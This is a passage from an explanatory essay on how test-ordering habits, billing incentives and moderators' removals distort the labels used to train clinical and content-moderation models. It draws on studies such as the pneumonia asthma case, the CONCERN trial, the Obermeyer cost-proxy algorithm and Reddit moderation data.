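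"The value" of a patient's lactate could mean the level in the blood, which exists whether or not anyone measures it, or the recorded result, which comes from testing a blood sample on a particular machine at a particular time. If nobody runs the test, there is no recorded result. Shahin and colleagues call the result undefined in this case, and use "missing" for a result that the laboratory produced and somebody lost.

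The level in the blood can't support the split because nobody knows it for untested patients. Suppose 10% of untested patients died. Perhaps nearly all of those who died had high lactate and nearly all the survivors had normal lactate, so a test would have predicted the deaths almost perfectly. Or perhaps lactate had nothing to do with death in this group. The hospital's records would be identical in both cases. In a small example with two possible lactate levels, Shahin and colleagues show that value and order together could carry either 0.247 or 0.556 bits of information about the outcome, with every recorded fact the same. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.)

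The recorded result fails for a different reason. A model needs an entry for every patient, so engineers fill the gaps with a code:

coded value = the result if staff ran the test, or −1 if they did not

The coded value is −1 exactly when the test was not ordered, so the value determines whether there was an order. In the notation of information theory, I(coded value; order) = H(order), where the left side is the information the two share and H(order) is the total uncertainty about whether a patient's test was ordered. The equation holds even if a hospital orders tests at random.

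Partial information decomposition is a standard method for dividing the information from two sources into parts that are shared, unique to one source, or available only from both together. When it is applied to the coded value and the order, the order's unique part is always zero. If doctors order lactate mainly when they suspect sepsis, the predictive power of their suspicion is counted as shared between the coded lactate value and the order, even if the lactate readings themselves add nothing.

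Other ways of handling missing test results don't help. If engineers keep only tested patients, everyone has an order, so there are no untested patients for comparison. If they fill in plausible values for the missing results, the answer depends on the rule they used to choose them.

### What a second hospital can show

Biology should work the same way in every hospital, while testing habits differ. Shahin and colleagues show that comparing hospitals can provide evidence against a biological explanation for a pattern, but finding the pattern in several hospitals doesn't prove that it is biological.

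When a model summarises each patient's file, comparing death rates across hospitals can test three assumptions together. The first is that the same physical condition leads to the same outcomes at every hospital. The second is that neither the order for a test nor the summary affects the outcome except through that condition. The third is that patients with the same summary have the same mix of physical conditions at every hospital. If all three hold, patients with the same summary must have the same death rate at every hospital. A reliable difference therefore shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one.

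Their worked example uses invented round numbers. At one hospital, 30% of patients have sepsis, and at another, 70% do. A model flags patients as high-risk and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the patient has sepsis. At both hospitals, 80% of patients with sepsis die, as do 20% of the others. The table covers 100 patients at each hospital.

| Out of 100 patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
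|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with sepsis | 27 | 63 |
| Flagged, without sepsis | 7 | 3 |
| All flagged | 34 | 66 |
| Deaths among the flagged | 23 | 51 |
| Death rate among the flagged | 67.6% | 77.3% |

The death rate among flagged patients is 0.2 + 0.6 × s, where s is the share of them who really have sepsis. That share is 79.4% at hospital A and 95.5% at hospital B, so the death rates differ by 9.6 percentage points even though sepsis is equally deadly at both. For a condition that is either present or absent, such a gap appears whenever the condition affects the outcome, is more common at one hospital than the other, and is flagged imperfectly.

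Suppose instead that the flag is always right, that 34% of patients at A and 66% at B have sepsis, and that patients with sepsis die more often at B because the care is worse. With suitable death rates for the other patients, every count in the records stays the same. But moving a patient with sepsis from A to B would raise the risk of death by 9.6 points, whereas in the original scenario it would not change the risk. About 340 flagged patients per hospital are enough to detect the gap reliably, but no number of patients would show which scenario produced it. If the two hospitals serve different populations, an analyst could mistake unequal care for a biological difference between those populations, or the reverse.

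Agreement between hospitals is also inconclusive, because differences in care could cancel out within every group of similar patients. Shahin and colleagues acknowledge that exact cancellation would be an unusual coincidence, so agreement gives the combined assumptions some support. But it is harder to rule out approximate cancellation that leaves a gap too small to notice.

Outside information can help, and a hospital could get it by checking the flag against careful diagnoses in a sample of patients. If both hospitals in the example treat sepsis equally well, the flag must be wrong 10% of the time to account for all the death rates, so an error rate of 2% would be evidence that their care differs.

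When staff run a test on everyone, such as a basic blood panel at admission, the analyst doesn't have to interpret why it was ordered, but must still account for the difference in patients between hospitals A and B. Shahin and colleagues give two sets of requirements for doing this. A single test is enough if it captures everything about the patient's condition that matters for the outcome and works identically at every hospital. For a condition that is present or absent, two imperfect tests are enough if the condition is more common at one hospital and each test is better than chance and equally accurate at both. The tests' errors must also be unrelated to each other and to the outcome among patients with the same true status. The analyst then has six unknowns: how common the condition is at each hospital, and how often each test is right in patients with and without it. The combinations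 of positive and negative results give six independent proportions, three from each hospital, so the analyst can solve for the unknowns and then calculate the death rates for patients with and without the condition.

The difference between the hospitals' patients caused the ambiguity, but it now helps resolve it. The data can't confirm that the conditions hold, but the conditions concern laboratory tests, which laboratories know about independently, rather than how hospitals treat people. The conditions are still hard to meet. For example, two blood tests may both mislead in a patient with failing kidneys, which makes their errors related. A hospital could also vary test ordering directly by randomising a new testing protocol across wards, much as a change in payment can reveal a coder's motives.

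### The asthma patients who looked safe

Doctors order tests so that they can act on the results, but Shahin and colleagues assume that ordering a test doesn't directly affect the outcome. When records contain both an illness and effective treatment for it, a model can mistake treated patients for healthy ones.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. Another program, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that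 a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana recalled that the doctors on the project considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model trained on those deaths therefore gave them low risk scores. If a hospital had used the scores to decide whom to admit, it would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had kept their death rate low. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, because those patients had received the same care.

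The project dropped the neural networks and used logistic regression instead. The regression model had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could correct its weight on asthma by hand. They could have repaired the networks for asthma too, but they worried that the networks might have learned a similar pattern that nobody had spotted, perhaps one involving pregnant women.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on the records of 9,847 of the pneumonia patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, and people can inspect and redraw each one. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. An expert can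 delete the asthma curve or reverse it, but deciding how much risk asthma should add is harder, because the records contain few asthma patients who went without the extra care.

The curves also showed gaps in testing. Staff had entered zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, when they assumed it was normal or had not measured it, and the model treated zero as a sign of low risk. For heart rate, 91% of patients had a zero and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the model had no examples of a measured heart rate of 80 to learn from.

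In his slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says the pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know who will die under the usual care, and the low score for asthma is correct for that purpose.

### A warning system built on nurses' attention

Removing all evidence of clinicians' behaviour would also remove useful knowledge. Agniel and colleagues argue that a test ordered at 4 am reflects the doctor's experience and examination of the patient, which often aren't recorded elsewhere. In 127 of their 210 comparisons, a test's timing and result together predicted survival better than either did alone.

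The CONCERN early-warning system (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) relies on this idea. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, which sets out the approach behind the system, worried nurses check a patient more often and write more comments, but other staff rarely read those comments. CONCERN turns the pattern of nurses' checks and notes into a risk score, which it updates every hour and shows to the patient's nurses and doctors as a green, yellow or red icon.

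*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a year-long trial in two American health systems. The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units either to see the CONCERN score or to continue as usual, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. At any given moment in their stay, patients in units with the score were 35.6% less likely to die (hazard ratio 0.644, 95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778). Their risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower. The paper also reports an 11.2% shorter stay, although its adjusted ratio of 0.914 implies 8.6%. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%, which could mean staff acted sooner.

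The rise in transfers also makes the fall in deaths harder to interpret. The analysis in the 2024 preprint followed each patient only until the first death, sepsis, cardiac arrest or unplanned transfer to intensive care. It counted 181 deaths in the units with the score and 265 in the others, but only included a death if none of the other events came first. A patient who died after an unplanned transfer was therefore not counted among the deaths. The units with the score had more of these transfers, so this way of counting could explain part of the difference in deaths. A count of all deaths in each group would show how much.

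Trials of other systems are less encouraging. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, pooled randomised trials and found no clear effect of predictive models on deaths. The odds ratio was 1.22, with a plausible range from 0.61 to 2.31, and they had very low confidence in this estimate. It excludes CONCERN, which reported a hazard ratio, because they kept hazard ratios separate. They also list a published correction to the CONCERN trial. That trial remains the best evidence that a model can benefit patients by using clinicians' attention, but it comes from only two health systems.

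### When attention becomes a preference about patients

A survival forecast that uses the hour of a blood test, like the forecast of night-time scans, can become a preference only when a hospital uses it to direct care. The question is whether patients with equal need get different scores because clinicians had already given some of them more attention.

Which patients gain depends on what the model learned to predict. The pneumonia models predicted death after treatment, so effective care lowered the score, and a hospital that followed the score would have taken care away from the patients who benefited most. CONCERN predicted deterioration, which its developers defined as the first cardiac arrest, rapid-response call, sepsis, transfer to intensive care or death. Some of these events are decisions by staff. More attention from nurses tends to raise the score, and the hospital then gives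 those patients even more attention.

CONCERN's developers wanted the score to follow nurses' worry, so that tendency isn't a latent preference. It would become one if the score also followed attention unrelated to worry. For example, two equally ill patients could be on different wards, one with a nurse who has four patients and checks hourly, the other with a nurse who has eight and checks every three hours. If the model treats frequent checks as a sign of worry, the patient on the better-staffed ward gets the higher score. A doctor who sees patients with high scores first will then reach the understaffed ward last, although nobody chose that order. Rossetti and colleagues' average results can't rule this out, because deaths could fall overall while some patients gained little.

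Patients whom nobody suspects of being ill are most at risk from this problem. A sepsis alarm trained on lactate orders will tend to give a low score to a patient whose lactate is coded −1, even if the test wasn't ordered because a busy doctor missed the signs. The alarm can alert the rest of the team to one clinician's suspicion, but it will do little for a patient nobody suspects is ill.

A hospital that wants to check whether a model favours patients on wards that order more tests can't treat equal lactate levels as proof of equal need, because the doctor who ordered the lactate test may have noticed something else. The anaesthetists' classes that Rusanov and colleagues used are a better measure of need because every surgical patient gets one, though anaesthetists also read the file. Better still, a clinician who hasn't seen the file could examine a random sample of patients. If patients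 whom that clinician judges equally ill get higher scores on wards that test more, the model favours patients on those wards.

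## What models learn from billing codes and costs

American doctors and hospitals bill insurers by submitting claims, which use standard codes to list the patient's diagnoses and the services provided. Claims are attractive as training data because they record a patient's care across different providers. But they cover only what somebody could charge for, and payment influences nearly every step in producing them.

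### How a visit becomes a claim

After a check-up for diabetes, the doctor writes a note. The doctor or a coder then picks a diagnosis code from the ICD and a service code from Current Procedural Terminology. Nassar, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models*, describe how coders judge the complexity of an office visit by rating the problems the doctor dealt with, the information the doctor reviewed and the risk to the patient. The doctor can bill for a given level only if at least two of the three ratings reach it. A stable chronic illness rates as low and a worsening one as moderate, so a doctor who writes "sugars slightly up" instead of "stable" may raise the fee, even though both descriptions are fair. The Peterson Health Technology Institute points out in *Administrative AI* (2026) that this link between notes and payment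 gives doctors a reason to document as completely as they can.

Insurers usually pay for a hospital stay according to the patient's payment group, and many groups have a higher-paid tier for patients with complications or other diseases. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, explain that a secondary diagnosis, one other than the main reason for the stay, can move the stay into that tier. A hospital may therefore earn more for the same operation if it notices anaemia in the patient's file. Coding intensity is the number and severity of the diagnoses billed for a given patient. It can rise because patients are sicker or because coders search harder for diagnoses.

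Staff or software then check the claim against the insurer's rules. The insurer can pay it, deny it, or pay only for a cheaper code, which the industry calls downcoding. The American Hospital Association, a trade body for hospitals, complains in *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) that some insurers downcode automatically, without reading the medical record. A dataset of submitted claims therefore reflects the hospital's reading of the patient, while a dataset of paid claims also reflects the insurer's.

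Some treatments need the insurer's approval in advance. According to the Peterson Health Technology Institute, insurers initially refuse about one request in ten. In Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run, only 12% of refusals lead to an appeal, but 82% of those appeals succeed. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that the patient didn't need the treatment. If nobody appeals and the patient goes without the treatment, there is no claim for it, so the need is missing from the data.

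The codes would be noisy even if payment did not influence them. An expert working with Nassar and colleagues disagreed with the professional coder's choice for 65 of 117 visits. The researchers work for Oracle Health, which develops coding software and so has an interest in showing that people code unreliably. But the studies they cite also found errors, with some codes too high and others too low. The US government estimated that 42% of Medicare claims for such visits in 2010 had the wrong code, and a Florida analysis found that doctors billed nearly 9% of primary care visits at too low a level.

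### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The clearest example of a model that turned spending patterns into a ranking of patients is a commercial algorithm studied by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019). American health systems applied algorithms of this kind to millions of people to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses. The algorithm used a patient's past claims to predict how much the patient would cost in the coming year, and its inputs did not include race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically became candidates for this help.

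Cost was the proxy label for illness, and the researchers checked it against measures of patients' health. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. At the cut-off for the programme, they had 26% more chronic conditions, and their blood tests and blood pressure readings showed more uncontrolled disease. These measurements matter because people with poor access to doctors probably have more undiagnosed illness.

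The gap arose because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Unequal access to care had lowered Black patients' costs, so the algorithm correctly forecast lower costs for them. An engineer who tested it only against recorded costs would have found little wrong. As with the home-nursing programme, the harm came from using an accurate forecast to decide who needed help. The score favoured patients the system already spent more on, although nobody had specified that.

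Obermeyer and colleagues then calculated who would qualify if the gap disappeared. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That calculation measures the gap but doesn't show how to build a better algorithm, so the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data with different labels. Black patients made up 14% of the top 3% when the label was total cost, and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the algorithm's maker on national data covering about 3.7 million patients. A version that combined predictions of health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%.

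This is unusually strong evidence, because the researchers changed the label and saw the ranking change. Most studies of records can only show that a habit and a score are correlated. A cost label can be defended, since health systems run these programmes partly to save money and sick people tend to be expensive. But neither cost nor illness measures how much a patient would gain from an extra nurse. Some very ill patients, for example, already have all the help that could make a difference.

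In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination from the tools they use in patient care. The rule doesn't specify which label those tools should be trained to predict. Replacing cost with illness as the label often means counting diagnosis codes, but hospitals also earn money from those codes, and software now helps produce them.

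### What the insurers measured in 2026

Hospitals now use two kinds of AI that affect claims. An AI scribe listens to the consultation and drafts the doctor's note. A coding tool scans notes and laboratory results and suggests diagnoses to bill. In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents 31 health insurers, published an analysis of what such tools might be costing its members. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reports the main estimate, which is that billing for more severe illness in hospital stays added $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of that, or about 70%.

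Among patients who had major bowel surgery, recorded partial blockages of the intestine rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and acid overload rose by 33%. More of these patients were also diagnosed with anaemia, but the number of blood transfusions did not increase. The association's analysts concluded that AI was finding more billable conditions in patients who were no sicker. Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026) quotes their explanation that a secondary diagnosis may be based on a single laboratory value, which software can easily detect.

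The American Hospital Association replied that the analysis "lacks the context needed" to judge the tools' effects on care or spending. Razia Hashmi, vice president of clinical affairs at the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents the insurers, said part of the increase might be correct coding but thought upcoding, or billing for more severe illness than the patient has, was more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

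In an earlier study from the insurers' side, Wennberg and colleagues examined hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025, focusing on anaemia from blood loss after childbirth. They divided the hospitals into those where this diagnosis grew by at least 30% and the rest.

| Share of maternity admissions | Anaemia code, spring 2022 | Anaemia code, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
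|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with high growth in the code | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In the high-growth hospitals, the diagnosis tripled while transfusions rose by only 0.4 percentage points, so a sudden rise in severe bleeding is unlikely. The new diagnoses could still be correct, because most women with the code did not have a transfusion even in 2022, and a doctor may treat mild anaemia with iron.

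Better evidence comes from an audit by one Blue Cross insurer. At a hospital system with exceptionally fast growth, the share of maternity admissions with the code rose from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Fewer than 20% of the coded cases the insurer reviewed met established criteria for the diagnosis. The insurer had chosen an extreme case and had a financial interest in the result, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary hospitals.

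The childbirth and bowel surgery examples don't show how much of the change is due to AI. Wennberg and colleagues grouped hospitals by growth in coding, not by whether they used AI, and inferred a connection because the tools spread over the same period. Coding intensity was already rising before then. They cite a study that found payments rose between 2012 and 2016 although patients were no sicker, and a government review that found the same trend towards billing at higher severity levels from 2014 to 2019. A hospital could test the connection by comparing its codes with its haemoglobin results before and after it switched the software on. The insurers had only claims, which rarely contain those results.

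### The case that earlier records were under-coded

Software companies say their tools correct years of incomplete documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). If they are right, the old records understated how ill patients were, and the new ones are more accurate. The audit of UCLA's hospitals, which found signs of many uncoded diseases, partly supports them, as does the Florida estimate of visits billed at too low a level.

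The maternity figures also fit this account better than the insurers acknowledge. The high-growth hospitals started at 4.0%, about half the rate elsewhere. If the other hospitals were coding correctly, roughly half of the later rise only brought the high-growth group up to their level, and the rest took it well past them. The low starting point may also partly reflect how the researchers chose the group, because hospitals with unusually low rates have more room to grow.

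Both accounts could be true of the same hospital. If the cases in the Blue Cross audit were typical, fewer than a fifth of the 23.5% were valid, so under 4.7% of maternity patients had a valid code. In that case, the original 2.9% may have been somewhat too low, but correcting it would explain only a small part of the increase.

The American Hospital Association also argues that hospitals really are treating sicker patients, because the population is ageing, chronic disease is more common, and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. These trends are plausible, but part of its evidence is circular. The association cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, which it calls a standard measure of how sick patients are. The index averages the weights of the payment groups that hospitals bill, so more intensive coding would raise it even if patients' health stayed the same.

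Insurers can also gain from severe codes. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* (2026) explains that the government pays private Medicare plans partly according to their members' diagnoses. The hospital association cites an official 2025 estimate that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. The same insurer can therefore gain from a severe diagnosis on one contract and lose from it on another. An engineer who pools claims from both kinds of contract would mix records from people who were paid to find illness with records from people whose payer wanted them to find less.

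Studies by researchers outside the dispute are smaller and mostly concern scribes. Advisory Board (2026) describes a multi-site study led by Lisa Rotenstein of the University of California, San Francisco. Clinicians with scribes brought in $167.37 more a month, which the researchers linked to additional visits and called nominal. The blog Awesome Capital (2026) summarises a second analysis, which compared doctors who adopted a scribe with doctors who never did. Adopters saw about 0.8 more patients a week and billed 1.81 more relative value units, which Medicare uses to price services. The extra units came to $3,044 a year for each doctor. Claim denials did not rise, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra billing came from more care or from fuller coding.

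Larger figures should be interpreted cautiously. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, reports that one health system gained $1,004 a month per provider. The same figure appears in Fierce Healthcare's *Rush, McLeod Health and FMOL Health report revenue gains*, where a customer of the scribe company Suki attributes it partly to an 18% increase in patients. Other early adopters saw no effect on billing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Early evaluation of AI scribes finds decreased burnout but limited financial ROI*. The independent evidence so far supports a modest increase in billing per doctor, but it doesn't establish how much of the insurers' $942 million comes from AI, particularly since that estimate covers hospital stays and these studies mostly cover office visits.

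### Payment also selects the software

In October 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute published a report on why some medical AI spreads faster than the rest. According to Owens's summary, *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care* (2026), the tools that have spread fastest fit fee-for-service payment, in which providers earn money for each service. Most of these tools do administrative work such as billing. AI that helps with treatment faces unclear rules on liability and weak standards of evidence, and there is often no way to get paid for it. The institute expects AI to make American health care more expensive and wasteful unless government and industry act together.

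Payment affects the records a model is trained on in two ways. It influences the people who write notes and choose codes, and it influences which software their employers buy to help them. A hospital may prefer a software scribe that both saves doctors time and increases billing to one that only saves time. If hospitals keep the products with the best financial returns, they can end up with software that favours expensive diagnoses, even if no programmer designed it to.

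The institute looked at other ways to pay and found none that suits every use. Payment for better outcomes could give hospitals a reason to invest in clinical AI. A fixed payment per patient removes the reward for extra services, but if the amount depends on how ill the patient appears, it can reward recording severe diagnoses, as it has in Medicare Advantage. Such a reform would change the direction of the skew in future training data but might not reduce it.

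The institute's April workshop summary points out that more complete coding raises spending even if every added code is correct, because prices were set when coders missed more. Both sides of the dispute tend to overlook this. Whether the codes are accurate is therefore a separate question from whether the spending is affordable. For a learned model, it also matters whether equally ill patients have equally complete records.

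### What counts as severe illness to a model trained on claims

The maternity figures can show how a change in coding would affect a model. If every woman who had a transfusion also had the anaemia code, then 20% of women with the code in the high-growth hospitals needed a transfusion in spring 2022, but only about 10% did by early 2025. A model trained on the older claims would overestimate the danger for a woman who received the code in 2025. A model trained on the newer claims would associate the code with less danger, and could underestimate the danger for a woman at a hospital that still reserves it for serious bleeding.

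The error runs in the opposite direction when the billing code is the label the model predicts. Suppose a regional health service trains a model on these codes to predict which new mothers will have anaemia, so that it can offer them home visits. If the model can identify the hospital from a patient's file, it will learn to give higher scores at hospitals where coders or software search more thoroughly for diagnoses to code. Two mothers with the same haemoglobin would then get different scores, and the service would unintentionally favour the one whose hospital codes more thoroughly.

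Whether or not the added codes are upcoding, the model would treat a difference in record-keeping as a difference in health. If the codes are false, it overestimates how sick patients are at the hospitals that added them. If they are true, it underestimates how sick patients are at hospitals that don't yet code as thoroughly, which may be poorer hospitals that can't afford the software. Returning to cost as the label wouldn't avoid this, because a secondary diagnosis can raise the price of a stay, and the same code then makes the patient look both sicker and more expensive.

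Larger models now learn from codes across whole populations. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a model called EHR-FM to predict the next code in the files of more than five million patients in Taiwan and the United States, then adapted it to forecast eleven diseases a year ahead. When set to flag 1% of people without a given disease, it identified over 40% of American cases and over 70% of Taiwanese ones.

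This study counts a patient as having a disease if their file contains its code, and dates the onset to the code's first appearance. This is probably a fair measure for lung cancer, since few doctors would enter that code lightly. For heart failure, the code depends more on the clinic's habits. The accuracy figures can't show how much the model is predicting the disease itself and how much it is predicting that a doctor will look for the disease and bill for it, because both lead to the same code.

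Sun and colleagues also found that, when data were scarce, adding records from the other country improved predictions more than repeating records from one site. Training on records from varied institutions might dilute a local billing habit, as defenders of scale hope, but that comparison scored models on how well they predicted codes. A direct test would need patients whose condition was measured the same way everywhere, such as women with equal haemoglobin after childbirth, and would compare the model's scores between hospitals that code anaemia at different rates. Obermeyer and colleagues did this kind of check for cost. Their result makes a similar effect from diagnosis codes plausible, but they did not measure how strong that effect is in a model like EHR-FM.

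### When software writes the records that train software

When staff accept a coding tool's suggestions, the hospital stores them alongside codes that people chose unaided. The next model may be trained on both, with nothing in the records to distinguish them. This can amplify a small coding habit even if payment never changes. The coder in the earlier example marked 730 of 1,000 borderline stays as complex. If a tool trained on those choices always enters the more likely code, it will mark all 1,000 as complex. A successor trained on the tool's output would learn that such stays are always complex, because that output would contain none of the coder's 270 decisions to the contrary.

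Human review can interrupt this process, and the American Hospital Association considers it essential. How much it helps depends on what reviewers look for. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026) trained a model entirely on AI-written notes and AI-assigned codes. Clinical experts checked a subset by approving or rejecting each proposed diagnosis, so they could remove false codes from the reference set but could not add diagnoses that the software had overlooked. The UCLA audit looked only for missing codes, so it could not detect false ones.

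The researchers, who work for the health-software company Veradigm and the data company Snowflake, used artificial notes to protect patients' privacy. Training raised the model's score for exact matches on diagnosis codes from 0.18 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect, on other artificial notes from the same process. The higher score shows that the model learned the labelling software's conventions, but the test didn't measure how well it would agree with a careful coder on a real patient's file.

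Artificial records could also weaken the influence of payment. Cook and colleagues started each note about a diagnosis from a code picked at random, so a hospital's billing history did not make profitable diagnoses more likely to be picked. The language model that wrote the notes and chose the remaining codes may still have learned billing habits from its own training. Engineers who use real claims can take a simpler precaution by storing with each code whether software suggested it and when the hospital began using that software. They could then correct a later model for the software's influence, much as they could correct the coder's model for payment.

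## What models learn from moderators' removals

Moderators decide what may stay up on an online platform, but they never look at most of what users post, whereas a hospital has to code every stay it wants to be paid for. The platform still ends up with a label for every post, because each one is either still there or gone, and engineers can train a model on those labels to predict what moderators would remove. Much of the research uses Reddit, which is divided into communities called subreddits. Each subreddit has its own written rules and volunteer moderators, and outsiders can check whether a comment has disappeared.

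### A comment's route through moderation

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a subreddit about Santa Monica, California. During an argument over a hotel's redevelopment, one user accused another of working for the businessman behind it. The subreddit has a rule against calling people paid shills because they disagree with you.

A comment like this appears on the site as soon as the user posts it. Moderators may come across it while reading the discussion, but usually something has to flag it first. According to *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of how Reddit moderators work, the flag can come from another user's report, Reddit's spam detection, or AutoModerator, a program that applies filters chosen by the community. Flagged comments go into a queue, where a moderator can approve or remove them. *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024)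 adds that moderators can re-sort the queue, so how soon a comment gets a decision may depend on the order the moderator on duty prefers.

*Bottom-up Systems at Scale* (Bhattacharya, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) explains that the public sees "removed" in place of a comment a moderator took down, and "deleted" if its author took it down. Neither word gives a reason, and the moderators' own log often doesn't either. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines five years of logs from 24 subreddits that had chosen to publish them. Of 3.7 million comments, only 594,000 had a reason that the researchers could interpret. Almost 40% of the comments were logged because moderators were reviewing the whole conversation, so moderators can remove a polite comment because of the quarrel around it.

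An author who disagrees with a removal can appeal, and moderators also overrule one another and their own software. About one in seven actions in the logs were part of a dispute, in which at least two moderators, human or automated, made opposite decisions. Bots took 44% of all actions. In 87% of the disputes, a bot acted first and a human made the final decision, usually to restore something the bot had removed. These subreddits are mostly about politics and other contentious subjects, so disputes may be rarer elsewhere.

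A training set seldom preserves this history. For one widely used collection, researchers saved comments as users posted them and checked 24 hours later which ones moderators had removed. The collection therefore labels a comment as removed even if moderators restored it on the third day, and as acceptable if they didn't notice it until then.

### Why "not removed" often means "not seen"

A moderator or a bot objected to every removed comment, but a comment that is still up may be acceptable, or no moderator may have read it. Patient files are selective in the same way, because they have no result for a test that nobody ordered. The missing test leaves a blank in the file, though, whereas an unread comment looks like one that a moderator approved.

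Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, estimated how much moderators miss. Their main dataset covered about 250 million comments, too many to read, so they used models to find likely violations and people to check them. For each of 97 popular subreddits, they trained a classifier to predict removal, using comments that moderators there had removed between May 2016 and March 2017 and an equal number that were still up. They ran all 97 classifiers on 5,000 random surviving comments from each subreddit and flagged a comment if at least 80 classifiers predicted its removal.

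Paid annotators checked a sample of the flagged comments for violations of eight norms that most large subreddits share, such as those against personal attacks, bigotry and abuse of moderators. Each annotator had practised on 30 comments and passed a test on the last ten. Three annotators judged each comment.

The calculation for one subreddit, r/videos, shows how the pieces fit together. In one run, the classifiers flagged 25% of its comments. About 20% of the flagged comments were real violations, as were about 1% of the others:

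0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0575

Nearly 6% of the surviving comments broke a norm. Park and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times on resampled data to see how much the result varied.

Across all 97 subreddits, 6.25% of surviving comments were violations in 2016–17, and 4.28% were in December 2020. Moderators removed only 4.86% of violating comments in 2016–17 and 10.54% in 2020. A model trained on the older records could therefore be given about twenty violations labelled acceptable for every one labelled a violation.

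Moderators may have read some of those comments and let them stand. Subreddits for pornography or political argument tolerate things that others ban, although the rate of violations was still 5.26% when Park and colleagues excluded both kinds. In other respects the estimate is probably too low, because the annotators saw each comment without the surrounding conversation and ignored rules unique to a single community.

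### What the gaps do to a model

If moderators never removed acceptable comments, a model trained on removals would learn the product of two probabilities:

P(removed) = P(violation) × P(moderators remove it, if it is a violation)

If moderators caught a random 5% of violations, every score would be a twentieth of what it should be. The model would still rank comments correctly, and an engineer could correct for the low scores by lowering the cut-off.

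Moderators remove some kinds of violation far more often than others. In 2016–17, they removed 34.5% of comments with pornographic links and 26.2% of those that abused or criticised moderators, but only 4.3% of inflammatory political claims and 4.1% of misogynistic or vulgar slurs. A model that recognised every violation perfectly would therefore learn a score of 0.26 for abuse of a moderator and 0.04 for a misogynistic slur. If a platform used these scores to decide which comments its staff should review first, they would review abuse of moderators before misogynistic slurs. That order would be a latent preference, because nobody would have chosen it, and a larger sample of the same removals would only confirm it.

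This can happen even if moderators aren't thin-skinned. Users often address complaints about moderators to the moderators themselves, who are then likely to read them. Park and colleagues point out that software can easily spot pornographic links by their web addresses, and that Reddit may put more pressure on communities to remove some kinds of content. The records contain the removals but not these reasons.

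In *Multilingual Content Moderation*, Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023) found that moderators made errors in both directions, removing inoffensive comments and leaving offensive ones up. They collected 1.8 million comments over three weeks from 56 subreddits in English, German, Spanish and French. The share of comments removed ranged from 0.23% in French to about 1.8% in English. The researchers read 1,238 comments and judged 28% of the removed ones offensive, compared with 20% of those still up.

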